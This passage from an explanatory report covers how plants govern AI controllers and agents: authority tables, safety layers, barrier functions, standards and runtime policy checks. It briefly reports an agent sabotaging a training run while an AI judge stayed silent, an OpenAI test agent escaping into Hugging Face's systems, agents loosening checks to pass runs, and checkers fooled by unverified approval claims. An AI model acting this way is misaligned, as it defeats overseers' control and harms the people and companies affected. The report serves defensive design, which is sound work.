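| Changing the model | Installing a new version of the AI controller | Supplier | Process engineer |
| Suspending a safety function | Disconnecting the level switch for an hour to test it | Shift supervisor | Process engineer and site manager together |

The AI controller sets the inflow every minute but makes none of these seven decisions. The safety instrumented system is the only machine assigned a decision. The supplier may make proposals but has no authority to decide.

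In every row except stopping, somebody other than the proposer decides. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (DeBardeleben, 2026) argues for the same separation in AI agents, so that the process that proposes an action is not its sole approver and auditor. Adding a second AI model may not achieve this. The paper cites simulated tests by the AI company Anthropic in which one agent sabotaged a training run it objected to. An AI judge that reviewed the record shared that objection and did not report the sabotage.

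Stopping is different because the tank could overflow while the system waits for approval. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence (2026)*, a survey of research on robots and other physical machines that run on learned models, likewise assigns rapid physical hazards to automatic protection. It reserves for people ambiguous cases, authorisation, the choice of how to recover, and serious decisions that leave time to think. It also allows a machine to resume only after someone has resolved the problem and renewed its authority to run, which is why the tank doesn't restart itself.

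A table like this is harder to follow at night, when the process engineer is asleep. The plant has to name a deputy or accept that some requests will be refused until morning. At a small site, one person may hold three of these roles, and then the roles are not separate in practice.

### The supplier sends an update

One evening the supplier offers a new version of the AI controller, which cut pumping costs by an average of 4% in the supplier's own tests. The operator reads the release notes and distrusts the new version because it lets the level run higher overnight, and she knows the gauge reads low when residue builds up.

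The supplier can propose a model but not install one, so the old version keeps running. The operator cannot evaluate a neural network and has no veto, but she has noticed something specific that the process engineer can test. The engineer replays a month of past nights through both versions, some with a falsified low reading, and compares the highest levels. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* warns against installing an update merely because it performs better on average. It suggests targeted tests for minor changes and a renewed evaluation when core behaviour changes.

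If the new version passes, the engineer may install it over the operator's objection, but the operator keeps the right to switch to manual control. Her objection stays on file, which makes it harder to blame her later for a failure she had little control over.

Waiting is risky if the update closes a security hole that attackers are already using. In that case, the plant can cut the supplier's remote connection and let the PLC hold the level by a fixed rule until the engineer arrives, but only because the tank can run without AI.

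The allocation also assumes that the supplier is technically unable to install anything alone. If a contract forbids it but the connection stays open, the supplier can still install things without authority. Suppliers can also withdraw a model. DeBardeleben recounts that in June 2026 the US government barred foreign nationals from using two of Anthropic's models. Anthropic could not check nationalities in real time, so it briefly suspended both for everyone. A plant that depended on either model would have lost its controller through a decision in which nobody on site took part.

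### The manager wants production and the operator wants to stop

On another night, one of the tank's two gauges reads 3.4 metres and the other reads 3.9. The operator wants to close the inlet, which would shut down the unit upstream. The operator reaches the site manager at home, who wants the unit to run until morning.

The manager outranks the operator on shift, but the table authorizes him to set the goals and her to stop the system. If he can reverse her decision with a phone call, she does not have that authority, yet she will still be the person on shift if the tank overflows. A similar conflict developed more slowly at Three Mile Island, where managers chose to keep the reactor running while the pipe clogged. Elish adds that the balance of power inside the plant may have kept worried operators from acting.

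The expected costs favour giving the operator authority to stop the system. If a needless stop costs €50,000 and a spill costs €5 million, stopping is cheaper whenever the chance of a spill exceeds 1%. Nobody can distinguish a 0.5% chance from a 2% chance over the phone at night, so it makes sense to settle beforehand who decides, and to choose someone who will err towards stopping.

The manager has other ways to protect production. He can buy stock elsewhere, pay for a better gauge, or ask the engineer the next morning whether a half-metre discrepancy should stop the plant. If the operator needlessly stops the tank every week, he can review the pattern with her. But punishing her for a single stop made in good faith would take away her authority, even if the table stayed the same.

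He may also know something she doesn't, for instance that the waterworks is about to run out of the chemical. Stopping could then endanger the town, and continuing might be the better choice. He should tell her, and she may change her mind. The argument also assumes that closing the inlet is safe. If the upstream unit cannot shut down, the engineer has to define in advance what stopping means, such as diverting the flow to a spare tank.

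### Whether the human or the machine should have the final say

A common principle of automation design says that the human must always have final authority. Inagaki and Sheridan (2012), in *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, argue that whether this is correct depends on the context. They compare a car that warns an inattentive driver with one that brakes by itself. In simplified form:

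P(warning prevents the accident) = P(car detects danger) × P(car detects that the driver is not braking) × P(driver responds)

P(automatic braking prevents the accident) = P(car detects danger) × P(car detects that the driver is not braking)

If the two detections succeed 95% and 98% of the time (invented figures), braking prevents 93% of these accidents. If drivers respond to four warnings in five, warnings prevent 74%. The car will misread a safe road as dangerous equally often in both designs, but the mistakes do more harm when the car brakes, because another car may hit it from behind.

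The same reasoning applies to the tank. An alarm at 4 metres relies on the operator to respond. If nobody does and the level reaches 4.5 metres, the trip acts automatically. Because a false trip shuts down the upstream unit and a false alarm is mostly a nuisance, the plant has reason to set the alarm early and the trip late, which leaves the final decision to the machine.

People find it harder to accept a machine that blocks their actions. Inagaki and Sheridan report driving-simulator experiments in which drivers readily accepted automatic braking but did not fully accept a car that blocked dangerous lane changes. The simulated car never made a mistake, so machine error cannot explain their reluctance.

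Aircraft makers have disagreed about such blocking for decades. In a modern airliner, computers relay the pilot's commands to the surfaces that steer the aircraft, and they can enforce a flight envelope, the range of speeds, angles and loads that the aircraft can safely bear. Airbus (2023) says the purpose is to allow the best performance while minimising the risk of losing control of the aircraft or damaging it. Airbus's limits are *hard*, so the aircraft will not exceed 2.5 g, two and a half times the normal load, however far the pilot pulls the stick. Boeing's 777 has *soft* limits. As the pilot nears one, warnings sound and the controls become heavier, but the pilot can still exceed it. The trade magazine Airways describes the same approach on the later 787 and 747-8.

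The case for soft limits, which operators can override, is that designers cannot foresee every situation. *Pilot Authority and Aircraft Protections* (Rogers, 1999), a paper for a pilots' union, cites an Airbus A320 that landed on a wet runway in Warsaw in 1993. Its software blocked reverse thrust until both main wheels carried enough weight, and the pilots could not override it. The aircraft was skimming on water, and by the time the wheels settled, too little runway remained. Rogers concludes that designers who try to eliminate pilot error may replace it with their own. He also notes that American rules make the pilot the final authority over the aircraft, which is hard to reconcile with software that blocks the pilot's commands.

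The case for hard limits is that people rarely make good use of the extra freedom soft limits give them. In flight tests that Rogers led, a small team of airline pilots practised pulling up to avoid the ground. They reached their targets faster and more consistently in an Airbus A330, whose hard limits let them simply haul the stick back, than in a 777, which has soft limits. In one violent pull, the 777 lost so much speed that it stopped climbing. The team still preferred soft limits, in case of a situation the designers had not foreseen. Rogers calls this a subjective judgement, and pilots do have an interest in keeping their authority.

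Supporters and opponents of letting pilots override an aircraft's hard limits have both cited the same near-disaster. In 1985 a China Airlines 747 fell about six miles over the Pacific before its crew recovered, pulling 5 g and tearing off parts of the tail. Pilots who wanted an override pointed out that hard limits would have prevented that pull. John Lauber of Airbus told Aviation Today (1999) that an Airbus would have lost altitude to maintain its speed and never entered the dive. He also opposed an override button because there was no data on which to base training for it.

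In the accidents at Warsaw and Three Mile Island, the side in control lacked the relevant fact, although the two cases seem to teach opposite lessons. At Warsaw the pilots had information that the software lacked. At Three Mile Island the operators were misinformed and switched off pumps that should have stayed on. A designer cannot know in advance whether the software or the people will be misinformed. A second, independent measurement helps whichever has the final say, and the final say can then differ from one function to another.

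Neither people nor the AI controller should be able to override the tank's 4.5-metre trip during operation, because it acts when little time remains and must work even if a dirty gauge has misled the operator. The 4-metre limit can be one that the AI controller is never able to exceed but people may exceed with the supervisor's approval. Either the operator or the safety system may stop the tank, and neither should be able to cancel the other's stop. People make the final decisions about goals, limits, the model and restarting, where there is usually time to think.

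### Autonomy in execution and autonomy over the rules

A machine can have final control of a valve without any authority over the rules it operates under. Wei, in *AI Autonomous Governance*, distinguishes "autonomy in execution", which concerns how to reach a given goal within given constraints, from "governance autonomy", which concerns whether the goal and the constraints are right. The distinction depends on who has the authority to set the goal and constraints, not on how well the machine plans.

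The plant's ordering agent might break "keep the waterworks supplied" into twenty smaller goals, change their order every hour and request a higher target level. Under Wei's test, all of this counts as execution. If the agent could raise the 4-metre limit to make room for a delivery, it would have autonomy over the rules. Wei would let AI systems check their own compliance with rules, but holds that people cannot delegate the choice of ultimate goals and values.

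The line can blur in practice, even when it is clear on paper. If the supervisor approves every request from the agent to exceed 4 metres, the agent in effect sets the working limit, though nobody gave it that authority. DeBardeleben describes a related problem with an agent that has to rescue a failed physics simulation. It can get the run to finish by loosening a tolerance or dropping a diagnostic check. Either change looks like a technical step towards the goal but alters the standard by which people would judge the result. He recommends auditing long sequences of actions, because each step can look reasonable while the agent's reach grows.

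DeBardeleben thinks the practical question is what an AI system "can actually change outside the chat window", and whether anyone can see and stop a bad action in time. A weaker model that can only submit requests for review may be safer than a stronger one with direct access to the equipment. He considers the question of whether an AI can be blamed mostly a distraction. Knowing that she may lose her job for misusing authority affects what a human operator does, but an AI system has no career to lose, and the consequences fall on the people and organisations around it.

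DeBardeleben's leading example is an incident in July 2026, when an AI agent under test at OpenAI escaped its test environment and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agent took about 17,600 actions over several days. On his reading, it was still pursuing the goal OpenAI had set after the containment failed. Blaming the model would not have explained how a test came to have real power over another company's computers, which is the more useful question.

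An obvious reply is that the law already holds companies liable for autopilots and medical devices, and could treat AI the same way. DeBardeleben agrees with much of this, but argues that liability arises after the damage, so a company has to turn it into permissions, approvals and records before the agent acts. He concedes that these are ordinary engineering controls. His argument is conceptual, and he has not measured how well such controls work. Still, although nobody can say what it would mean for the ordering agent to deserve blame, an engineer can list every setting it is able to change, which gives a plant something to check.

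Holding people responsible still matters because people decide how much an agent may change. If a site manager can save money by widening the agent's permissions, but the night operator is blamed for any spill that results, the manager has little reason to keep those permissions narrow. Whoever grants the permissions should therefore be held responsible for what the agent does with them.

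## Limits built into the control system

Whoever sets a machine's permissions also needs separate equipment to enforce them. If the AI controller enforced its own limits, a fault in the controller could also remove them. On the tank, the AI's output is therefore only a request. Equipment that the AI cannot reprogram checks the request and determines what reaches the valve.

### Layers of protection

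Process engineers arrange protection in layers, and each layer catches what the one before it missed. The tank already has three: normal control by the AI controller and the PLC, the alarm at 4 metres, and the safety instrumented system's trip at 4.5. The last layer is physical relief, which needs neither software nor electricity. The tank has an overflow pipe at 4.8 metres that leads to a spare tank. A pressurised vessel would have a relief valve, which a spring holds shut until the pressure inside forces it open.

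If the layers fail independently, their failure rates multiply. In a hypothetical plant, the operator misses one alarm in 10, the safety system fails one time in 200, and the overflow pipe is blocked one time in 100. A runaway level would then end in a spill once in 10 × 200 × 100 = 200,000 cases. With two runaways a year, the plant could expect one spill every 100,000 years on average.

An estimate of spill risk that relies on an alarm is credible only after someone has checked that the alarm works independently of the level gauge. Residue on the gauge can cause a runaway. If the alarm uses the same gauge, it won't sound, and a spill becomes ten times as likely as estimated.

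Adding protective devices is also only the second-best option. *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (Bureau of Indian Standards, 2024), which reproduces the international report ISO/IEC TR 5469, gives the order of priority in IEC 61508, the main standard for electronic safety systems. Designers should first make the process inherently safe, then add guards and protective devices, and lastly inform users. For the tank, a narrower inlet pipe would limit the inflow regardless of the software's commands.

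### Safety integrity levels

IEC 61508 grades each safety function by its safety integrity level (SIL). For a function needed no more than once a year, the SIL sets the permitted probability of failure on demand, which is the average probability that the function will not work when needed. The process industry has a related standard, IEC 61511, whose main part dates from 2016 and was amended in 2017 (IEC, 2026).

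| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Fails less often than |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 1 time in 10 |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 1 time in 100 |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1 time in 1,000 |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 1 time in 10,000 |

The probability depends heavily on how often the plant tests the function. A safety function rarely has to act, so a fault can go unnoticed until the next test. Suppose the tank's level switch, logic and valve together develop such a fault once in 50 years, and the plant tests them every year. On average, the fault appears half a year before a test finds it. The function is out of action for half a year in every 50, a probability of 0.01. Testing every six months halves this to 0.005, the one in 200 from the example above, and moves the function from SIL 1 to SIL 2 on this measure.

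An AI controller can make these figures wrong without changing the safety system. With two runaways a year and an operator who misses one alarm in ten, the trip has to act about once in five years. If the AI saves on pumping by running the tank close to its limit, and runaways increase to 20 a year, the trip has to act twice a year and spills become ten times as frequent. The table above also no longer applies, because IEC 61508 uses dangerous failures per hour for functions that act more than once a year.

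The probabilities also cover only random failures, such as a corroded switch. A programming error is in every copy of the software from the start and causes what engineers call a systematic failure whenever certain conditions arise. To prevent such failures, the standards regulate how people specify, write and test safety software. Those rules assume that someone can write down what the software should do, which is difficult with a neural network.

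### A simple controller behind a complex one

The Simplex architecture, developed by Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University in the 1990s, lets a plant use a complex controller that nobody can verify. It pairs that controller with a simple one that engineers have verified, and a decision module chooses between them. For the tank, the complex controller is the AI, and the simple one is a fixed rule in the PLC that closes the inlet.

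The decision module only has to determine whether the simple controller could still keep the tank's level safe if the AI's next choice were the worst possible, not whether the AI's choices are good. Engineers can work this out beforehand. Suppose the level can rise by at most 10 centimetres a minute, the module checks it once a minute, and the valve takes two minutes to close gently. The level could then rise 10 centimetres before the next check and another 20 while the valve closes. To keep the level below 4 metres, the simple controller must take over at 3.7 metres.

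The safety argument now depends on the simple controller, the decision module and the gauge. The supplier can replace the neural network every month without changing that argument, but the process engineer still has to check whether the new version runs the tank closer to its limits.

A fixed switching point wastes capacity. The simple controller takes over at 3.7 metres even when the level is rising by only a centimetre an hour. A better rule would account for how fast the tank is filling.

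### A control barrier function for the tank

A control barrier function allows fast filling while there is plenty of room and slows it as the room runs out. The arithmetic is easiest on a smaller tank in the same plant, with a floor area *A* of 2 square metres and a maximum level *Lmax* of 5 metres. If *L* is the current level, the room left is

*h* = *Lmax* − *L*

The tank is within its limit as long as *h* is zero or more. The barrier condition restricts how fast *h* may shrink:

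d*h*/d*t* ≥ −α*h*

The engineer chooses α, which limits how fast the tank can fill. If α is 0.1 per minute, the level may rise at a rate of no more than a tenth of the remaining height per minute. The permitted rate falls as the level rises and reaches zero when the tank is full, so the level can approach 5 metres but never pass it.

To turn this into a limit on the inflow, recall that the level rises at the inflow minus the outflow, divided by the floor area. The room shrinks at the same rate:

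d*h*/d*t* = −(*q_in* − *q_out*) / *A*

Substituting this into the barrier condition gives

−(*q_in* − *q_out*) / *A* ≥ −α(*Lmax* − *L*)

Multiplying both sides by −*A* reverses the inequality. Adding *q_out* then gives the permitted inflow:

*q_in* ≤ *q_out* + *A*α(*Lmax* − *L*)

With the level at 4.5 metres and an outflow of 0.3 cubic metres per minute, the limit is

0.3 + 2 × 0.1 × (5 − 4.5) = 0.4 cubic metres per minute

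When the tank level is 4.5 metres, the PLC cuts an AI request for an inflow of 0.6 to 0.4, but lets a request for 0.35 through unchanged. At 3 metres the limit would be 0.7, so the request for 0.6 would go through. Without this filter, an inflow of 0.6 would raise the level from 4.5 metres to 5 in just over three minutes. With it, the remaining room below 5 metres halves about every seven minutes.

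The value of α determines how early the filter acts. With α at 0.1 per minute, the filter starts to trim a request for 0.6 when the level reaches 3.5 metres. At 1 per minute, it doesn't start until 4.85 metres and then has to cut the flow much faster.

A fixed cap on the inflow would be simpler, but a cap low enough for a nearly full tank would also make an empty one fill more slowly. According to the Bureau of Indian Standards text, simple limits can restrict an AI component so much that it behaves like the limiter, which removes the benefit of using AI. The text recommends barrier functions for systems whose state responds to the controller with a delay.

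The guarantee depends on how often the PLC checks and how far the equipment can reduce the inflow. At 4.9 metres the formula allows an inflow of 0.32 cubic metres per minute. If the outflow pump stops just after a check, and the next check is a minute away, the level rises by 16 centimetres and passes 5 metres. The PLC must therefore check more often or keep a margin. If the upstream unit cannot deliver less than 0.35 cubic metres per minute, even its lowest inflow breaks the condition above 4.75 metres, and the engineer would need somewhere else to send the liquid.

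### When the level gauge reads low

The filter limits the measured level, which may differ from the real one. Here is what it does on the small tank when the gauge reads half a metre low and the outflow stays at 0.3.

| Real level | Gauge reading | Permitted inflow | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 m | 4.0 m | 0.5 | The tank fills faster than it should |
| 5.0 m | 4.5 m | 0.4 | The tank is full and still filling |
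| 5.5 m | 5.0 m | 0.3 | The level would settle here if the walls were high enough |

If the AI keeps requesting 0.6, the real level passes 5 metres after about seven minutes, even though the filter's arithmetic is correct. A faulty flow meter can do the same damage, since reading the outflow 0.1 too high has the same effect on the formula as reading the level half a metre too low.

A mathematical proof about the filter doesn't show that the gauge is clean, so the engineer can allow for the error by entering 4.5 metres as the maximum in the formula, which leaves a tenth of the tank unused. She can also fit a second gauge and have the PLC use the higher reading. Neither measure replaces the safety instrumented system, whose level switch has to work on a different principle from the gauge so that the same residue doesn't disable both.

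### DeepMind and the cooling of Google's data centres

Google's AI laboratory DeepMind built the best-known industrial example of AI control within such limits. In 2016 it gave data-centre operators a system that recommended cooling settings. The operators said that carrying out the recommendations took too much effort and asked whether the system could do it itself. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes the resulting controller.

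Every five minutes, the AI sent readings from thousands of sensors to a cloud service, where neural networks predicted how different actions would affect energy use. The software discarded low-confidence actions and checked the rest against the operators' constraints. It then sent the best remaining action to the data centre, where the local control system checked it against its own constraints. If the AI broke a constraint, the system automatically switched to a neutral state. Operators could also leave AI mode at any time, and ordinary rules would take over without a sudden change in the cooling.

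The local check is the most important of these measures for governability, because the data centre would still refuse a prohibited action even if a fault in the cloud software disabled the cloud checks.

At launch, the system used 12% less energy per unit of cooling than the data centres had used before. After nine months the saving was about 30%, while the training examples had grown from roughly 12 million to over 80 million. DeepMind had confined the AI to a narrow operating range, accepting smaller savings as a result. The figures are DeepMind's own, and comparing a plant with its past cannot rule out other causes of the improvement. Gamble and Gao did not report how often the limits took effect, which would have been the best evidence that they worked.

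*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) reports a later experiment with a fairer comparison. An AI trained by reinforcement learning, in which software learns from the results of its actions, alternated days with a conventional controller at two sites. The AI used about 9% less energy than the conventional controller at a university and about 13% less at a building with shops, flats and a clinic.

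For each decision, the software sampled 100,000 combinations of settings that respected the fixed limits on the equipment. A group of neural networks then predicted each combination's energy use and its effect on 24 constrained measurements, such as temperatures. The software discarded any combination that seemed likely to break a constraint, allowing an extra margin where the networks disagreed. It usually chose the remaining combination with the lowest predicted energy use.

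Luo and colleagues could guarantee the limits on settings, because software can refuse to send a value outside the range. They could not guarantee the limits on future measurements, which held only if the networks predicted correctly. They tolerated small violations and adjusted the system manually when necessary. The small tank has the same two kinds of limit, but one line of arithmetic connects its inflow with its level, and a chiller plant has no equation that simple. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports that the AI handed control back to the conventional controller when it could find no safe action. The survey classes the work as two field experiments, not a lasting deployment.

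It is unclear how much of Google's data-centre cooling is under AI control today. Google's *Driving sustainable innovation for society* reports that in 2025 its data centres used only 9% more energy than their computers did, but does not mention AI control. Google's 2016 claim that AI cut cooling energy by up to 40% is still the industry's best-known benchmark, according to Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026), which adds that such figures may be a poor guide to what other operators would save.

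Most data-centre operators do not want this kind of control. In the *Uptime Institute Global Data Center Survey 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026), only 31% of operators said they would let a properly trained AI choose settings such as cooling temperatures within predefined ranges, down from 35% a year earlier, while 71% would let it analyse sensor data or rank alarms. Smolaks (2025), in *Lack of trust will hinder adoption of AI-based controls*, lists common objections, including loss of control, opaque decisions and a lack of accountability. Predefined ranges only partly address the first of these. Smolaks also reports that the supplier Vigilent has applied machine learning to cooling since 2008 and says this has never caused an outage. If Vigilent's AI has a problem, the equipment goes to a safe state, which is full cooling rather than shutdown.

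### Yokogawa's distillation column

At a chemical plant in Japan, the control-system manufacturer Yokogawa and the chemical company JSR let a reinforcement-learning system run a distillation column, which separates liquids by their boiling points. The system took over work that people had been doing by hand. The trial lasted 840 hours over 35 days, from 17 January to 21 February 2022, according to Automation World's *Artificial Intelligence Autonomously Controls JSR Chemical Plant*.

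Yokogawa (2022) explained that staff had adjusted the valves on their own judgement because neither PID control nor advanced process control could handle this part of the process. PID control, the standard industrial method, corrects a valve according to the size, persistence and rate of change of the error. Advanced process control coordinates several PID loops. The companies called the trial a world first and said it confirmed that such AI could be safe in a real plant.

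In March 2023, ENEOS Materials, the successor to JSR's synthetic-rubber business, agreed to officially adopt the AI as regular plant equipment after it had controlled the column for almost a year, according to Yokogawa (2023). That announcement is too old to show whether the AI still runs the column in 2026.

A year of good operation is strong evidence that the AI can do the job, but weak evidence about rare accidents. A column that had an accident once every three years on average would still have about a 72% chance of getting through a given year without one. Showing from operating experience alone that a controller meets even SIL 1 or SIL 2 would take far longer than most plants are willing to wait, so engineers rely for safety on separate equipment that they can analyse and test.

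### What the standards say about AI and safety functions

ISO/IEC TR 5469 covers both AI controllers that work beside a safety function and AI inside the safety function. One reason to put AI inside is that a camera with a neural network might detect someone standing in the bund around the tank, which no simple switch can do. But classifiers often fail silently, by giving wrong answers with high confidence.

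The report sorts uses of AI by how close they come to the safety function:

- Level A: the AI is part of the safety system while it runs.
- Level B: engineers use AI only to develop the safety system.
- Level C: the AI is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly.
- Level D: the AI is outside and cannot affect it, because the designers have separated the two and constrained the AI's behaviour.

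It also sorts the technology into three classes. Engineers can develop Class I technology under existing safety standards. Class II technology needs additional methods, which engineers can identify. For Class III technology, nobody yet knows a set of methods that would reduce the risk enough, so it is acceptable only at level D, the only level at which the AI may continue to learn in service. According to the Bureau of Indian Standards text, deep-learning models are likely to fall mostly into Class II or III.

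The tank's AI controller seems to belong at level D because the safety system has its own switch and valve, but a strict reading would put it at level C. The report's example of level C is an AI that changes how often the safety system has to act, as the AI that caused 20 runaways a year did. At level C, the owner would have to freeze the controller's model before use and find suitable methods to assure it. A Simplex design or a barrier function would help keep the controller at level D by preventing the AI from pushing the tank towards the trip.

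TR 5469 only describes options, but its successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, will impose requirements. DIN, the German standards institute, lists the first part of TS 22440 as requirements for using AI in safety functions, protecting AI systems with non-AI safety functions, and using AI to develop safety functions. The ISO/IEC comment period on a draft of the third part, which contains examples, closed on 11 April 2026.

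IEC 61508 is also close to a new edition, the first since 2010. Voting on the general part closed on 13 November 2026, but IEC (2026) still lists it as in development. The new general part clarifies the position of AI and limits the related requirements to the analysis of hazards and risks. The software part, which is at the same stage, adds an annex of guidance on data-driven systems, according to IEC. Whether the plant has to follow any of these standards depends on the law and the plant's contracts.

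### Who can rewrite the limits

Beyond the analysis of hazards and risks, the new IEC 61508 sets no requirements for dealing with deliberate attacks and refers engineers to separate security standards. An attack in 2017 showed how closely safety and security are connected.

Attackers worked their way through the network of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia to the computer that engineers used to program the safety instrumented system. Their malware, now known as Triton, could change the instructions in the safety controllers. Some of the controllers detected a fault and shut down part of the plant, apparently because the attackers had made a mistake. Investigators looking for the cause found the malware. Nobody was hurt, but attackers with this access could have disabled the protection and then driven the process into a dangerous state.

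The controllers had a physical key switch that could block reprogramming during operation. Someone had left it in the position that allowed changes.

In any layer that runs on software, a person with the right access can change the limit. The tank's trip point, for example, may be a number in a controller's memory, which that person can change from 4.5 to 45 without going near the tank. The safety system would keep running and pass a check of its power supply, but it would never close the valve. Its safety integrity level (SIL) would be meaningless, because the calculation assumed that the engineer's limit would stay unchanged.

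The intruder can also be an AI agent, as when an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face. If a plant's ordering agent could reach the safety controllers, it might change a limit simply because the limit blocked a delivery.

The plant can reduce the risk by keeping the key in the locked position and storing it where two people have to sign for it. It can also put the safety controllers on a network that neither the AI nor the supplier's remote connection can reach. Regularly comparing the controllers' program with the approved copy would reveal a change that got past these barriers, provided the comparison runs on a separate computer. The overflow pipe needs none of these measures because it can't be reprogrammed, which is a good reason to keep some physical protection even when the software looks reliable enough on its own.

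### What fixed limits cannot express

A limit can only refer to something the plant measures. If a tanker driver connects the hose to the wrong inlet and pumps in a chemical that reacts with the tank's contents, the level may stay at an acceptable 3 metres while toxic gas forms above the liquid. *Structural Alignment for Reliable Industrial AI* (Xiao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "hidden infeasibility" for cases in which a crucial constraint is missing from both the data and the machine's objective. The controller then finds a solution that looks valid but is impossible or dangerous in practice. In the tanker example, a better optimiser would not help, because none of its inputs distinguishes the wrong chemical from the right one.

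Limits on individual machines can also fail to control the machines' combined effect. Three tanks may each stay below a 4-metre limit while the site holds more chemical than the fire brigade has planned for. An engineer who foresees this can add a limit on the total. However, Sharma and Pursiainen argue that the worst infrastructure crises exceed what designers had imagined, so some of the limits needed in those crises will always be missing.

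Other rules are hard to express as a number. The ordering agent should buy only from approved suppliers, keep heavy traffic away from the school, and not treat an email from a stranger as an instruction from the manager. Whether it complies depends on who made a request, for what purpose, and what else the agent has done that week. Valve positions and liquid levels don't contain that information, so the plant has to check the agent's proposed actions against a written policy before they reach the equipment.

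## Checking an AI agent's actions against written policy

Suppose the plant's ordering agent is allowed to request transfers of liquid from the storage tank to the spare tank. One night it requests an unusually fast transfer and says the shift supervisor has approved it. Both tanks are within their limits, so nothing in the control system stops the pump. But the approval may have come from a forged email, or the supervisor may have approved a different transfer an hour earlier.

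Other rules concern a sequence of steps, such as reading a stranger's email and then placing an order the stranger asked for. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) points out that software can enforce such a rule only while the agent is running.

Software called a runtime governance layer checks each action an AI agent proposes against written policy, and allows, changes or blocks it before it reaches the equipment. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* separates voluntary compliance, in which the agent calls the checker and may skip the call, from enforced compliance, in which no action can reach the equipment except through the checker. Only enforced compliance gives a guarantee that anyone can verify. On the tank, enforcement means that the transfer pump accepts the agent's commands only through the layer, and that the agent has no password for the pump.

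### From a sentence to an enforceable rule

Suppose the plant's written policy includes the rule "No transfer above the normal rate without the shift supervisor's approval." Koch (2026), in *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls*, rewrites such requirements as a list of seven items: who acts, what they do, what the action affects, under which condition, what the software then decides, what evidence it keeps, and who is accountable for the rule. For the tank, the rule applies when the ordering agent starts a transfer through the pump at more than 1 cubic metre per minute without a valid approval. The software then cuts the rate and logs the decision, and the process engineer is accountable for the rule.

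The engineer still has to choose where the data come from, where the software intercepts the command, and what happens when data are missing. Each choice loses some of the policy sentence's meaning.

| Step | What the engineer specifies | What gets lost |
|---|---|---|
| Condition | Requested rate above 1 cubic metre per minute | "Normal" used to depend on the weather and the state of the pump, and two simultaneous transfers at 0.8 would both pass |
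| Data source | The approval system and the duty roster | The roster shows who should be on shift, which may differ from who is there |
| Enforcement point | The software that relays the agent's commands to the pump | Someone who starts the pump by hand bypasses the rule |
| Default when data are missing | Treat the approval as absent | During a leak, a fast transfer may be the safest action |
| Record | The supervisor's name, the time and the approved rate | The supervisor may have clicked without looking |

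Koch uses the term "policy fidelity" for how well a control preserves the meaning of the original requirement. The engineer can repair some of these losses, for example by applying the limit to the total flow into the spare tank and by letting an operator drain a leaking tank by hand. But she cannot make software detect whether the supervisor thought about the request.

An approval can also go out of date before the pump starts. Bhadane, Yerramsetti and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Control for AI Agents*, propose tying each approval to the facts it was based on, cancelling it when a relevant fact changes, and checking again at the moment of action. Suppose the supervisor approves a fast transfer when the spare tank is 40% full, and a tanker then unloads into it. The approval lapses even if the transfer would still fit, because the supervisor approved it for a tank that was 40% full. Bhadane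 and colleagues do not claim to have shown that this works in production.

Some requirements should not become runtime rules. Koch reserves runtime enforcement for clear-cut rules where the software can observe the relevant facts before the agent acts and a later review would come too late. In his invented example of a purchasing agent, "only approved vendors" and "purchases above €5,000 require human approval" meet these conditions. A requirement to rank suppliers fairly does not, so he assigns it to the system's design, periodic audits and human review.

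The ordering agent has a similar instruction to spare the town heavy traffic. Reviewing the delivery pattern each month would serve the town better than turning the instruction into a fixed rule. If an engineer banned deliveries between three and four in the afternoon, the software would enforce the ban perfectly, but the tankers might all arrive at five to three and cause the traffic the instruction was meant to prevent.

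### Why the checker needs plant data

One shortcut is to have a language model read each request and judge whether it is safe. *The Limit Is in the Input, Not the Model* (Taukoor, Wang and Shankararaman, 2026) tested four language models on 15 pairs of cases. Both cases in a pair had the same command, but the state of the machine made it safe in one and unsafe in the other. For example, "Open inlet valve for filling" is safe when a mixing tank is 50% full but unsafe when it is 96% full.

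No model could reliably distinguish the two cases in a pair when given only the command, or the command and the written rules, because the inputs for both cases were identical. When the researchers added the machine's state, the best model got both answers right in 13 of the 15 pairs, and the worst in none. An ordinary program that applied the rules got all 15 pairs right, but those same rules had defined the right answers.

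Simple accuracy scores hid the problem. Given only the command, one model refused everything and was right 66% of the time, while another allowed everything and was right 34% of the time. The scores differed only because 33 of the 50 test cases were unsafe. People choosing a checker for a plant should therefore look at how often it gets both halves of a pair right.

Claims of approval were another weak point. In ten of the test commands, the sender claimed to have approval but offered no evidence. A model that translated commands into controller changes proposed an action for all ten, even after being instructed to refuse unsafe requests. Llama Guard 3, a model that screens text for harmful content, flagged only one. The checking layer has to look for the approval in a system that the agent cannot write to, because flagging a claim does not establish whether it is true.

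Taukoor and colleagues wrote the test commands themselves, used fairly small models and did not run anything on equipment, so the scores are weak evidence of how today's best models would perform. The argument about missing information applies to a model of any size.

### Blocking, changing and asking

Research on rules for software agents distinguishes *regimentation*, which blocks a forbidden action before it happens, from *sanctioning*, which penalises it afterwards. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) applies the distinction to machines that act in the physical world. Sanctions are a poor way to control the ordering agent because it has no career that a penalty could damage, and because a penalty cannot reverse a chemical spill.

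An enforcement monitor that blocks in advance traditionally has three possible outcomes: allow, modify or deny. Qin and colleagues add a fourth, escalate, which passes the decision to a person. On the tank, the outcomes might look like this:

- **Allow:** the agent requests a transfer at 0.8 cubic metres per minute, which is below the normal rate.
- **Modify:** the agent requests 1.4 without approval, and the layer reduces it to 1.
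- **Deny:** the agent requests a transfer into a tank that it has no permission to use.
- **Escalate:** the tank's two level gauges disagree, so the layer asks the supervisor.

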